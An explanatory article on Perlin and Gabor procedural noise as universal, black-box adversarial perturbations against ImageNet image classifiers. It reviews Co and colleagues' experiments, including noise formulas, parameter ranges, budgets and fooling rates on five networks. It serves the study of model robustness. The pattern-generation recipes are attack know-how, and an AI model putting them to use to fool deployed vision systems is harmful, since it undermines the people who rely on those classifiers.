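# Perlin and Gabor Noise as Universal Low-Frequency Adversarial Perturbations

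## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and what is procedural noise?

Perlin noise and Gabor noise are formulas from computer graphics that generate textures from a few parameters and a random seed. Film studios and game developers use these textures to make computer-generated marble, clouds or water look irregular and natural. The same textures also cause image-recognition software to make mistakes. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, added faint Perlin and Gabor patterns to 5,000 photographs and tested several neural networks on the results. One Perlin pattern raised the share of photographs that Inception v3, a well-known network, mislabeled from 22% to 73%.

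A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern that changes a model's output on a large share of images when added to them. People often also claim that the effective patterns are low-frequency and that they reveal a sensitivity common to networks of different design. Whether either claim holds depends partly on how one defines "frequency" and counts a success.

### Classifiers, perturbations and the budget

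An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains about 150,000 numbers. The classifier returns a probability for each category it can recognise and labels the picture with the most probable category. Most experiments on procedural noise use networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with one correct label from 1,000 categories.

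Co and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a tabby cat. For the original image, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.706 to "tabby" and 0.221 to "tiger cat". After the noise is added, the top label is "shower curtain" at 0.236, followed by "tabby" at 0.157 and "quilt" at 0.140. The top label is now absurd, but the noise has mostly reduced the classifier's confidence rather than made it confident in "shower curtain".

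An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is meant to make a model give the wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Attackers mostly use procedural noise for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do.

The size of a perturbation is usually limited by a budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the most that any pixel value may change. With a budget of 16, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116, a change of up to about 6% of the full range of 255. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. Co and colleagues use 16 in their main experiments, while other work in this field uses 10 or 12.

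The budget is a rough stand-in for the real requirement that the picture still look the same to a person. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often just make out a distortion of 4%, which is why the inventors of universal perturbations called theirs "quasi-imperceptible". At 6%, an attentive viewer will often notice the pattern. Co and colleagues concede that broad patterns tend to be more visible than fine ones at the same budget, so two patterns within the limit of 16 can differ a good deal in visibility.

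### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, where each query means sending one image and reading the output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Co and colleagues add an intermediate grey-box setting, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and hopes the attack also works on the original model.

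Some black-box services return only the top label, so the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked. Others return the probabilities, so the attacker can also tell how close a failed attempt came.

Co and colleagues work with both grades of access. They need only labels when they draw patterns at random and count the errors. Labels are also enough when they tune one pattern to fool as many images as possible, because the number of errors in a batch is already a graded score. When they tune a pattern to a single image, they let the attacker read the probabilities, because a yes or no gives the search almost no information. In either case, the attacker has reason to limit queries, since a paid service charges for them and a long run of odd-looking images may reveal the attack.

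### One pattern for many images

Early work on adversarial perturbations treated each image as a separate problem. The attacker computed a perturbation for one photograph, usually with full knowledge of the model, and had to begin again for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017, asked whether a single perturbation could serve for nearly all photographs. They looked for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions at once:

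- its size stays within a limit ξ, so that ‖v‖ ≤ ξ;
- for an image x drawn at random from natural photographs, the model's label for x + v differs from its label for x with probability at least 1 − δ.

A small δ means the pattern works on almost every image. They found such patterns for all six networks they tried. With a budget of 10, the patterns changed the label of between 78% and 94% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The white-box method computed each pattern from 10,000 other photographs, so the patterns worked on images that weren't used to make them.

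There was no strong reason to expect that one small perturbation could fool a classifier on most images. A classifier in effect divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and the smallest perturbation that fools it on a given photograph moves the image straight toward the nearest border. If the borders around different photographs faced in unrelated directions, no single small step could cross most of them, and the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as a random one with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random perturbation must be at least ten times as large as theirs to fool a classifier on a typical image. On one network, CaffeNet, they also compared their universal pattern with random vectors of the same overall length. The universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while the random vectors changed 10%.

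They explain this by proposing that the borders have directions in common. They collected the shortest border-crossing direction for many photographs and found that most of these lie close to a subspace containing only a tiny fraction of the directions in which an image can change. A vector drawn at random from the 100 leading directions of that subspace fooled nearly 38% of new images, almost four times as many as random noise did. Finding the subspace required the model's gradients, so an attacker without them would need some other way to guess which patterns lie in it.

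"Universal" means that a single pattern fools a network on most images. Whether the pattern also fools other networks is a separate property, called transferability. The two properties often occur together. For example, the pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

### Three measures of success

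Papers on universal perturbations report success in at least three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

- The **universal evasion rate** of a pattern is the share of images that get a wrong label once the pattern is added. It compares the model's answer with the truth, so it includes images that the model already got wrong without the pattern.
- The **fool ratio** is the share of images whose predicted label changes once the pattern is added. It compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer and ignores the truth.
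- The **input-specific evasion rate** belongs to a set of patterns. It is the share of images that get a wrong label under at least one pattern in the set.

Take ten imaginary images, of which the model labels seven correctly and three wrongly from the start, and two patterns, A and B.

| Images | No pattern | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
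| 5, 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong, new label | wrong, same label |
| 9, 10 | wrong | wrong, same label | wrong, same label |

Under pattern A, seven images have the wrong label (1 to 4 and 8 to 10), so its universal evasion rate is 70%. The pattern changes only five labels (1 to 4 and 8), so its fool ratio is 50%. Pattern B has a universal evasion rate of 60% and a fool ratio of 30%. The input-specific evasion rate of the pair is 90%, because only image 7 is classified correctly under both patterns.

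A blank pattern, which changes no pixels, would have a fool ratio of zero and a universal evasion rate of 30%, so the model's starting error is the baseline for judging a universal evasion rate. A pattern can score below that baseline by correcting some of the model's mistakes, but this is rare in practice. The two measures differ only on images that the model misclassified to begin with, so for any one pattern the gap between them is at most the starting error. For the ImageNet networks that Co and colleagues tested, the starting error ranges from 20% to 29%.

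Papers do not always use the same names for these metrics. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), a workshop paper from the same group, reports a "universal evasion rate" that compares the predicted labels before and after the noise is added and ignores the true labels, so it is a fool ratio by the definitions above. The workshop paper also uses a budget of 12 instead of 16.

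The two papers' results for plain random noise, which both use as a baseline, show how much this matters. On Inception v3, the median "universal evasion" of random noise is 13% in the workshop paper and 27% in the longer one. Most of the 27% is the 22% of photographs that the network gets wrong even without noise, so the noise itself is hardly more harmful in the longer paper.

For attacks on single images, Co and colleagues also report a success rate, which is the input-specific evasion rate among the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. In the imaginary example, it would be six out of seven.

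### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern completes per pixel. Vertical stripes that alternate between light and dark and are each 4 pixels wide complete one cycle every 8 pixels. Their frequency is 1/8, or 0.125, and 28 cycles fit across an image 224 pixels wide. Stripes 40 pixels wide complete one cycle every 80 pixels, so their frequency is 0.0125 and fewer than three cycles fit across the same image. The highest possible frequency is 0.5, which occurs when the stripes are one pixel wide.

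Real pictures can be built from stripes. The Fourier transform breaks an image down into a weighted sum of sine waves (Fleet and Jepson, 2005, *Notes on Fourier Analysis*). Each wave is a set of soft-edged stripes with its own frequency and direction, and each wave's weight is how much of it the image contains. Adding all the waves together, each in its proper position, restores the image exactly. In *A Survey of Procedural Noise Functions*, Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues compare the list of weights to a musical chord, which one can describe by naming its notes.

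Photographs consist mostly of slow, low-frequency waves, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same broad area, such as sky or wall, and so look similar. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the frequency content of a standard set of small photographs and found it concentrated in the low frequencies. They therefore use "high" and "low" as relative terms. Random pixel noise contains all frequencies equally, so it is high-frequency compared with a photograph. Fog changes a picture mostly in the low frequencies.

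Co and colleagues call a pattern low-frequency when it has a low edge frequency, meaning that its edges are widely spaced. They note that spectral analysis uses "frequency" differently. Both definitions usually rank two striped patterns in the same order, but they can differ because sharp edges require high-frequency waves. If the 40-pixel stripes have crisp edges, they consist of a sine wave of frequency 0.0125 plus weaker waves at three times that frequency, five times, seven times and so on. The 0.0125 wave carries about 81% of the pattern's energy, and the rest is at higher frequencies that the edge frequency doesn't capture.

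### Where procedural noise comes from

"Procedural" means that a texture is described by code instead of stored as a picture. Ken Perlin worked on the Disney film *Tron* in 1981, and he recalls in *In the beginning* that the machine-like look of everything in it frustrated him. Computers then had too little memory for detailed texture images, so in 1983 he wrote a function that computes a random-looking pattern on demand. *An Image Synthesizer* (Perlin, 1985), the paper in which he published it, explains that the function has no visible features outside a narrow range of sizes, so a designer can control the scale of the detail, and that combinations of it produce convincing marble, fire, clouds and water. Film and game studios adopted it widely, and in 1997 it earned him a technical award from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, whose citation he reproduces in *Noise and Turbulence*.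 Gabor noise, which sums many copies of a small striped patch, followed in 2009.

Procedural noise was not developed to fool classifiers, but Co and colleagues noticed that it looks much like the universal perturbations researchers had computed from a network's weights. Those perturbations showed bands and swirls, which nobody could fully explain, rather than static. Co and colleagues guessed that procedural noise might also act like them, which would let an attacker skip the white-box computation. Each of their two noise functions has four adjustable parameters, whereas an attack that works on the pixels directly has to search a space of more than 100,000 dimensions.

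## How is a Perlin or Gabor pattern made and added to an image?

A noise function takes a position in the image and returns a number. To make a pattern, an attacker evaluates the function at every pixel, scales the results to fit the perturbation budget and adds them to the image. Perlin noise is smooth, so Co and colleagues pass it through a sine function to turn it into bands, while Gabor noise already has stripes.

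### Perlin noise

Perlin noise starts from a square grid whose cells are usually many pixels wide. Each grid point has a random gradient, an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction the noise rises there. To avoid storing an arrow for every grid point, the program keeps a shuffled list of whole numbers and a list of arrows. It looks up the grid point's column and row in the first list and uses the result to pick an arrow from the second. A grid point therefore gets the same arrow every time, until a new random seed reshuffles the list and produces a new pattern.

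For a position inside a cell, the function then takes three steps:

1. It measures the offset from each of the cell's four corners to the position.
2. It takes the dot product of each offset with that corner's arrow: it multiplies the two horizontal parts, multiplies the two vertical parts and adds the results. The dot product is positive if the position lies on the side that the arrow points to.
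3. It blends the four dot products into one number and gives nearer corners more weight.

The blending uses a polynomial. If the position lies a fraction t of the way across the cell, the right-hand corners get the weight s(t) and the left-hand corners get 1 − s(t), where

s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³.

The same rule applies from bottom to top. As t goes from 0 to 1, s(t) also rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at both ends. A quarter of the way across, the far corners have a weight of only 0.10, instead of the 0.25 that linear interpolation would give. Both the slope and the curvature of s are zero at the ends, so neighbouring cells join without a visible crease. *Perlin Noise With Octave, Java, and OpenCL* (2012) points out that the noise is always 0 at the grid points. At each of these points, the offset to the corner there is zero and the other three corners have no weight.

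Here is the calculation for the exact centre of one cell, with the cell's width and height taken as 1.

| Corner | Arrow | Offset to the centre | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

At the centre, t is 0.5 in both directions and s(0.5) is also 0.5, so each corner has a weight of one quarter. The noise value is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. The highest possible value is about 0.71, which occurs when all four arrows point straight at the centre.

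A single layer of this noise has detail of roughly one size. To get finer detail as well, Co and colleagues add up several layers, called octaves, and halve the size of the grid cells each time:

S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λy), for n from 1 to Ω.

Here p is the single-layer noise, λx and λy are the width and height of the largest cells in pixels, and Ω is the number of octaves. If the largest cells are 40 pixels wide and there are four octaves, the layers have cells 40, 20, 10 and 5 pixels wide.

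This formula weights every octave equally, whereas Perlin originally halved the weight from one octave to the next, according to Lagae and colleagues. Co and colleagues report that octaves beyond the fourth hardly change the image. That would be surprising with equal weights, because the fifth octave would be 16 times as steep as the first. Their program may therefore have used smaller weights for the finer octaves.

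### From smooth noise to bands

The last step is the sine colour map, which replaces each noise value S with

G = sin(2πφS),

where φ is the sine frequency. As the noise rises by 1, the sine completes φ full cycles, so the pattern swings between light and dark many times over a single hill.

Suppose φ is 5. The noise value of 0.25 at the centre of the example cell gives 1.25 cycles, where the sine is at its peak of +1. A noise value of 0.15 gives 0.75 cycles, where the sine is at its lowest point of −1. With a budget of 16, the first position becomes 16 steps lighter and the second 16 steps darker, so a difference of 0.1 in the noise is enough to span the full range the budget allows.

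The two positions can be close together. Along the horizontal line through the middle of the example cell, the contributions of the two left-hand arrows cancel and the noise is s(t)/2. It reaches 0.15 at t = 0.39, which is between four and five pixels from the centre if the cell is 40 pixels wide.

The bands follow lines of equal noise value, like contour lines on a map. They are narrow where the noise changes quickly and wide where it changes slowly, so one Perlin pattern contains bands of many widths and directions.

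Perlin patterns thus have four adjustable parameters:

- the horizontal wavelength λx;
- the vertical wavelength λy;
- the number of octaves Ω;
- the sine frequency φ.

If λx is much larger than λy, the noise changes slowly from left to right and quickly from top to bottom, and the bands become long horizontal streaks. Co and colleagues let both wavelengths and the sine frequency range up to the side length of the image, and use between one and four octaves.

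The width of the bands depends on more than one of the four parameters. Near a grid point, a single layer of noise rises at a rate of 1 per cell width in the direction of the arrow, so one light-dark cycle takes about λ/φ pixels, where λ is the cell width and φ is the sine frequency. Cells of 40 pixels and a sine frequency of 5 give a cycle of about 8 pixels, or a spatial frequency of about 0.125 cycles per pixel. Doubling the sine frequency or halving the cell width halves the cycle.

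Stripes with a cycle shorter than two pixels show up in an image as coarser stripes. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) used a wavelength of 60 and a sine frequency of 36 for its Perlin patterns. If the paper's program follows the formula above, the cycle near a grid point is about 1.7 pixels long, so the bands that appear there are coarser than the parameters specify.

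### Gabor noise

Gabor noise is built from copies of the Gabor kernel, a small patch of stripes that fades toward its edges. The kernel is a cosine wave, which makes the stripes, multiplied by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that makes them fade. The noise function centres the copies on random points in the image and adds them up where they overlap.

In the general form that Lagae and colleagues describe, each patch can have its own width, wavelength, orientation and random weight. Co and colleagues give every patch the same values, so the texture looks alike all over the image. They also fix the size of the patch and the number of points so that the patches always fill the picture. That leaves four parameters:

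- the width of the Gaussian, σ;
- the wavelength of the stripes, λ;
- their orientation, ω;
- the isotropy, ξ, which is the number of directions in which the stripes run.

The angle ω gives the direction across the stripes, so an angle of zero makes them vertical. With ξ = 1, all stripes run the same way. With ξ = 2, the function averages two sets of stripes at right angles, which gives a cross-hatched texture. With ξ = 12, the stripes run in 12 directions, 15 degrees apart, and the texture has almost no preferred direction. Co and colleagues found that larger values made no visible difference. In the workshop paper, they used only single-direction patterns, which left three parameters to vary.

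The frequency content of Gabor noise is easy to predict. Lagae and colleagues explain that the sum of many identical patches contains the same mix of frequencies as one patch, and that a patch's frequencies cluster around that of its cosine wave. A pattern with a wavelength of 8 pixels therefore has most of its energy near 0.125 cycles per pixel, before any further processing. Wider patches make the cluster tighter. The frequencies of Perlin noise can't be controlled as directly, because the spacing of its bands varies across the image.

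The raw sum has uneven contrast because overlapping patches reinforce one another where their stripes line up and cancel where they are out of step, leaving dull grey areas. Neyret and Heitz (2016), in *Understanding and controlling contrast oscillations in stochastic texture algorithms*, found this problem in a range of texture methods, including Perlin and Gabor noise. They introduced a way to measure it, the spectrum of variance, and a way to correct it.

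Co and colleagues use this correction, called variance normalisation, on their Gabor patterns. It boosts the faint areas until the pattern swings between its lowest and highest values everywhere. This helps an attacker because faint areas leave most of the budget unused. The correction also moves energy to multiples of the original frequency, and it moves more as the stripes get closer to flat light and dark bars.

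The sine colour map has a similar effect on Perlin noise, since a sine wave spends two-thirds of each cycle more than half its amplitude away from zero. But when Co and colleagues tried the sine map on Gabor noise, it hid the kernel's stripes. When they tried variance normalisation on Perlin noise, they got flat images with few edges.

### Two meanings of lambda and sigma

The two papers by Co and colleagues print different formulas for the Gabor kernel, and neither quite matches the software they used. The longer paper identifies it as OpenCV, a free image-processing library. OpenCV's documentation defines σ as the standard deviation of the Gaussian and λ as the wavelength of the stripes. A copy of OpenCV's source code in Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project* contains the corresponding formula. In the table, r is the distance from the centre of the patch and u is the distance measured across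 the stripes.

| Source | Gaussian | A larger σ makes the patch | Wave | A larger λ makes the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues, longer paper | exp(−πσ²r²) | narrower | cos(2πu/λ) | broader |
| Co and colleagues, workshop paper | exp(−πσ²r²) | narrower | cos(2πλu) | thinner |
| OpenCV | exp(−r²/2σ²) | wider | cos(2πu/λ + ψ) | broader |

The printed Gaussian comes from the computer-graphics literature. Lagae and colleagues write the same expression with a in place of σ and correctly call a the inverse width. Co and colleagues call σ the width in both of their papers, which is true of OpenCV's formula but not of the one they print. The wave in the workshop paper also follows the graphics convention, in which the parameter is a frequency, but the text of both papers describes λ as the thickness of the bands.

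The parameter ranges in the workshop paper show that σ and λ are measured in pixels, as in OpenCV's formula. Co and colleagues drew both from between 1.5 and 9. If λ were a frequency in cycles per pixel, even the smallest value would be three times the highest frequency that an image can contain. If σ worked as printed, a value of 1.5 would correspond to a standard deviation of about a quarter of a pixel, and each patch would shrink to a dot. As pixel measurements, all the values make sense except wavelengths between 1.5 and 2 pixels, which are too short for an image to show. So a large λ means broad stripes in both papers, and a claim that large values of λ work well is a claim about low frequencies.

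OpenCV's formula also has a phase offset, ψ, which shifts the stripes within the patch. The published formulas correspond to an offset of zero, which puts the middle of a light stripe at the centre of the patch. OpenCV's default is a quarter of a cycle, so the centre falls on the border between a light and a dark stripe.

The fixed patch size limits the effect of σ. In the workshop paper, the patch is 23 by 23 pixels, so its edge is 11 pixels from its centre. With σ = 9, the Gaussian still has 47% of its full height at that distance, and the stripes stop abruptly instead of fading. Increasing σ further would change the patch very little. This may be one reason Co and colleagues found that σ had little influence on how well a pattern worked.

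### Scaling and clipping

Co and colleagues describe two rounds of clipping, which limits values to a permitted range. They first clip the pattern to between −16 and +16. A sine wave that runs from −1 to +1 would pass through unchanged and alter no pixel value by more than 1, so the program must scale the pattern up before clipping it. Multiplying by exactly 16 preserves the bands' soft edges, but a much larger factor would push most of each band past the limit. Clipping would then leave almost uniform bars with sharp edges, which contain more high-frequency energy.

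The second round of clipping happens after the pattern is added to the photograph, and it keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. Where the pattern is lightest, it would raise a pixel value of 250 to 266, but clipping reduces this to 255, so the pixel changes by only 5. The pattern is therefore weaker in bright skies and black shadows than in mid-tones, and the same pattern changes different photographs by different amounts.

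The Perlin and Gabor formulas each give one number per position, with no term for colour. The natural way to use that number is to change red, green and blue by the same amount, which produces a grey pattern. The random noise that Co and colleagues use as a baseline changes each red, green and blue value separately, moving it up or down at random by 16, the most the budget allows. So if a Perlin or Gabor pattern causes more errors than random noise, the cause must be how the changes are arranged rather than their size.

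Some papers give the budget on a scale from 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues use budgets up to 0.0465 in their main experiments, which is about 12 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues suspected that the visual flaws of Perlin noise, such as its tendency to line up with the grid, might also weaken it as an attack, so they tried two alternatives from computer graphics.

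Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a triangular grid. The function skews the square grid until each cell is a diamond, then divides each diamond into two equilateral triangles. Each corner still has a random gradient, but the noise value at each position depends on three corners instead of four. The function multiplies each corner's dot product by (r² − d²)⁴, where d is the distance to the corner and r is the distance at which the corner's influence ends, then adds the results instead of interpolating between them. With r² = 0.5, one of the two usual settings, a corner's influence reaches zero exactly at the opposite side of the triangle.

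The reduction grows with the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, a position depends on 5 corners instead of 16. Yan and colleagues used two-, three- and four-dimensional versions, though a flat image can show only a slice of the three- and four-dimensional ones. They set the grid spacing to 40 pixels for ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm has no sine colour map, so its noise lacks the bands typical of the Perlin patterns.

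Worley noise scatters random points over the image and gives each pixel a brightness that depends on its distance to the nearest point, so it needs no gradients. This produces irregular cells that resemble paving stones or cracked skin, with a crease wherever the two nearest points are equally far away. Lagae and colleagues classify it as a texture function related to noise rather than a noise function.

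The only parameter is the number of points, which Yan and colleagues set to 50 or 100. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel is on average about 16 pixels from the nearest point when there are 50 points and 11 pixels when there are 100. Their algorithm gives each pixel the same value in red, green and blue, except at the random points, which it colours pure red.

### Four numbers instead of 150,000

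A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and a 299 by 299 image, the size Inception v3 takes, has 268,203. Once the random seed is fixed, four numbers determine how a Perlin or Gabor pattern changes every one of these values.

The parameter space is small enough for an attacker to search almost by brute force. Ten values for each wavelength and for the sine frequency, combined with one to four octaves, give 4,000 Perlin patterns. If the attacker instead raised or lowered each colour value in the smaller image by 16, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 possible patterns.

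Nearly all of those patterns lie outside the Perlin and Gabor families, as Co and colleagues acknowledge. Neither function takes the photograph as an input, so neither can follow the outline of a cat or leave the background untouched. Neither can tint an image if all three colours change together. A Gabor pattern can't combine fine stripes in one corner with broad ones in another, because all its patches are identical. A Perlin pattern has bands of different widths, but they curve around the hills of the noise, and the attacker can't choose where each width appears. An attack that adjusts pixels individually has none of these restrictions, but it needs either the model's gradients or many more queries to use that freedom.

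Co and colleagues suggest other colour maps as one way to enlarge the family of patterns. Another would be to give every Gabor patch its own width, wavelength and orientation, but with 100 patches the attacker would have 300 numbers to search. The larger family might also contain a smaller share of effective patterns. Co and colleagues warn that extra parameters may reduce procedural noise's success rate, which is high even when an attacker picks the parameters at random.

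## How many images and models does one pattern fool?

Co and colleagues tested the patterns on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They generated 1,000 Perlin patterns and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters, added every pattern to every photograph with a budget of 16, and recorded the top label each time. As a baseline, they did the same with 10,000 patterns of random pixel noise.

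Co and colleagues tested five networks. VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The fifth is a copy of Inception ResNet v2 that other researchers had adversarially trained, meaning they retrained it on perturbed images to make it more robust. These designs appeared between 2014 and 2017 and were standard choices at the time of the study, but they are now about a decade old, and the figures below don't describe the image models of 2026.

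### One network, thousands of patterns

For Inception v3, the universal evasion rates spread out as follows.

| Pattern | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The fooling rates of all 10,000 random-noise patterns fall within two percentage points of each other. Perlin and Gabor patterns vary enormously, and the weakest fool no more images than random noise does. So using Perlin or Gabor noise doesn't guarantee success, although most random choices of parameters work fairly well. With 5,000 photographs, the sampling error on each rate is about 0.7 percentage points, far less than the gaps between the three medians.

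An attacker who can't query the network has to choose a pattern without testing it, so the median is the fairest single figure for this kind of attack. Finding the one that reached 73.2% requires scoring all 1,000 patterns.

The histograms for Gabor noise have two humps, most clearly for the two copies of Inception ResNet v2. Many Gabor patterns work well and many work badly, with fewer in between. This split is much weaker for Perlin noise.

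### Correcting for mistakes the network makes anyway

The rates above include the 22.3% of photographs that Inception v3 mislabels without any noise, but it is easy to correct for them. Of the 5,000 photographs, the network gets about 1,115 wrong and 3,885 right without noise. Under the strongest Perlin pattern it gets 3,660 wrong. Even if all 1,115 original mistakes are among them, the other 2,545 must be photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The pattern therefore breaks at least 2,545 of 3,885, or about 65%. In general, if E is the universal evasion rate and e is the error without noise,

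share of correctly labelled images broken ≥ (E − e) / (1 − e).

This is a minimum because noise occasionally turns a wrong label into the right one. For each label the pattern corrects, it must have caused one more photograph to be misclassified to reach the same total.

On this measure, the median Perlin pattern makes Inception v3 misclassify at least 46% of the photographs it had classified correctly, compared with 34% for the median Gabor pattern and 6% for random noise. The correction lowers all the figures but makes procedural noise look stronger relative to random noise. The median Perlin pattern seems about twice as harmful as random noise before the correction and more than seven times as harmful after it.

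### The same pattern on five networks

Co and colleagues report results for one Perlin pattern on all five networks. Its 73.2% on Inception v3 equals the maximum in the table above, so this pattern is probably the strongest of the 1,000 for that network. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 take smaller images than the Inception networks, so "one pattern" presumably means one set of parameters rendered at two sizes.

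| Network | Error without noise | Error with the pattern | Correct photographs broken, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 69% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 65% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 48% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32% |

The networks that make more mistakes without noise are also fooled more often by it. Their higher starting error explains part of this in the uncorrected rates. But the last column excludes the starting error, and there the order is the same and the differences are still large. A pattern that turns four-fifths of VGG-19's correct answers into wrong ones does the same to less than half of Inception ResNet v2's.

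The pattern is clearly universal on the first three networks. Whether it is universal on the fourth and fifth depends on how many images count as "a large share of images". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed at least 78% of labels on every network they tried, with a smaller budget, but they computed a separate pattern for each network.

### Where the 98.3% comes from

Co and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack can fool classifiers on up to 98.3% of inputs. That figure is the input-specific evasion rate of all 1,000 Perlin patterns together on VGG-19, and no single pattern reaches it. To achieve it in practice, an attacker would have to try up to 1,000 patterns on each photograph until one worked.

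| Network | Any of 10,000 random patterns | Any of 1,000 Gabor patterns | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% |

Even random noise scores high on this measure. On Inception v3, a typical pattern of random noise gives an error of 27.0%, hardly above the starting error, yet 46.8% of photographs are misclassified under at least one of 10,000 such patterns. Some photographs evidently lie so close to the border between two labels that random noise will move them across it after enough attempts. Perlin noise still does far better than random noise with a tenth as many attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain its result.

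A wrong top label can be close to the correct one. ImageNet has separate categories for "tabby" and "tiger cat", and many people would accept either. Co and colleagues therefore also counted the photographs for which at least one pattern pushed the correct label out of the network's top five. Perlin noise did this for 92.6% of photographs on VGG-19, 79.5% on Inception v3 and 53.6% on the adversarially trained network. Without noise, the correct label is missing from the top five in 4.5% to 9.5% of cases. So for most photographs, some Perlin pattern does more than make the network confuse two similar categories.

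### The wrong labels

Patterns only occasionally push most photographs toward the same wrong label, as might happen if a pattern resembled one particular object to the network. The most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of the photographs for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and to at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns.

The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 is an exception, with "window screen" accounting for 37.8% of the wrong labels it caused. It fooled the network on 61.8% of photographs. Another Gabor pattern did so on 58.9%, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of its wrong labels. A pattern evidently doesn't need to resemble any one category to be effective.

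Perlin noise produces certain wrong labels more consistently, notably "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found much the same in a separate experiment, reported in *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Their most common wrong labels were "brain coral", "spider web" and "shower curtain" with a grid spacing of around 60 pixels, and "doormat", "fountain" and "television" with a spacing of around 2.5 pixels.

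### Some photographs almost always fail

The same photographs tend to fail whichever pattern is applied. A universal evasion rate of 50% would therefore be closer to half the photographs failing under every pattern and the rest under none than to each photograph having an even chance of failing under any given pattern.

For each photograph, Co and colleagues calculated the share of patterns under which the network mislabelled it. On all five networks and for both types of noise, one large group of photographs was mislabelled under almost every pattern and another under almost none, with few photographs in between. The second group was larger for the more robust networks.

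However, a photograph that the network misclassifies without noise will usually stay misclassified with it, so it falls in the sensitive group whether or not the noise has any effect.

The workshop paper avoids the problem by counting changed labels. In it, Co and colleagues added 1,000 random Gabor patterns with a budget of 12 to 5,000 photographs and tested VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The results showed the same split. On Inception v3, a quarter of the photographs changed label under at most 0.3% of the patterns, while another quarter changed label under at least 65.6%. On VGG-19, the corresponding figures were 18.4% and 90.0%.

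The same experiment gives fool ratios for single Gabor patterns.

| Network | Random noise, median | Gabor, 25th percentile | Gabor, median | Gabor, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.1% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 32.8% | 34.9% | 36.9% |

A typical Gabor pattern changes between a third and just over half of the labels, about two to three times as many as random noise. ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a model's resistance to one kind of noise does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

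The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed about 70% of its labels. They changed only 51% to 53% of labels on ResNet-50 and 38% to 39% on Inception v3, but still did better than three-quarters of all the Gabor patterns on both networks.

Co and colleagues also measured how much the noise changed the model's output probabilities, which can change even when the top label stays the same. For each photograph, they took the largest change in any category's probability, then averaged over all photographs. The median Gabor pattern produced an average change of 39 percentage points on VGG-19, compared with 14 for random noise.

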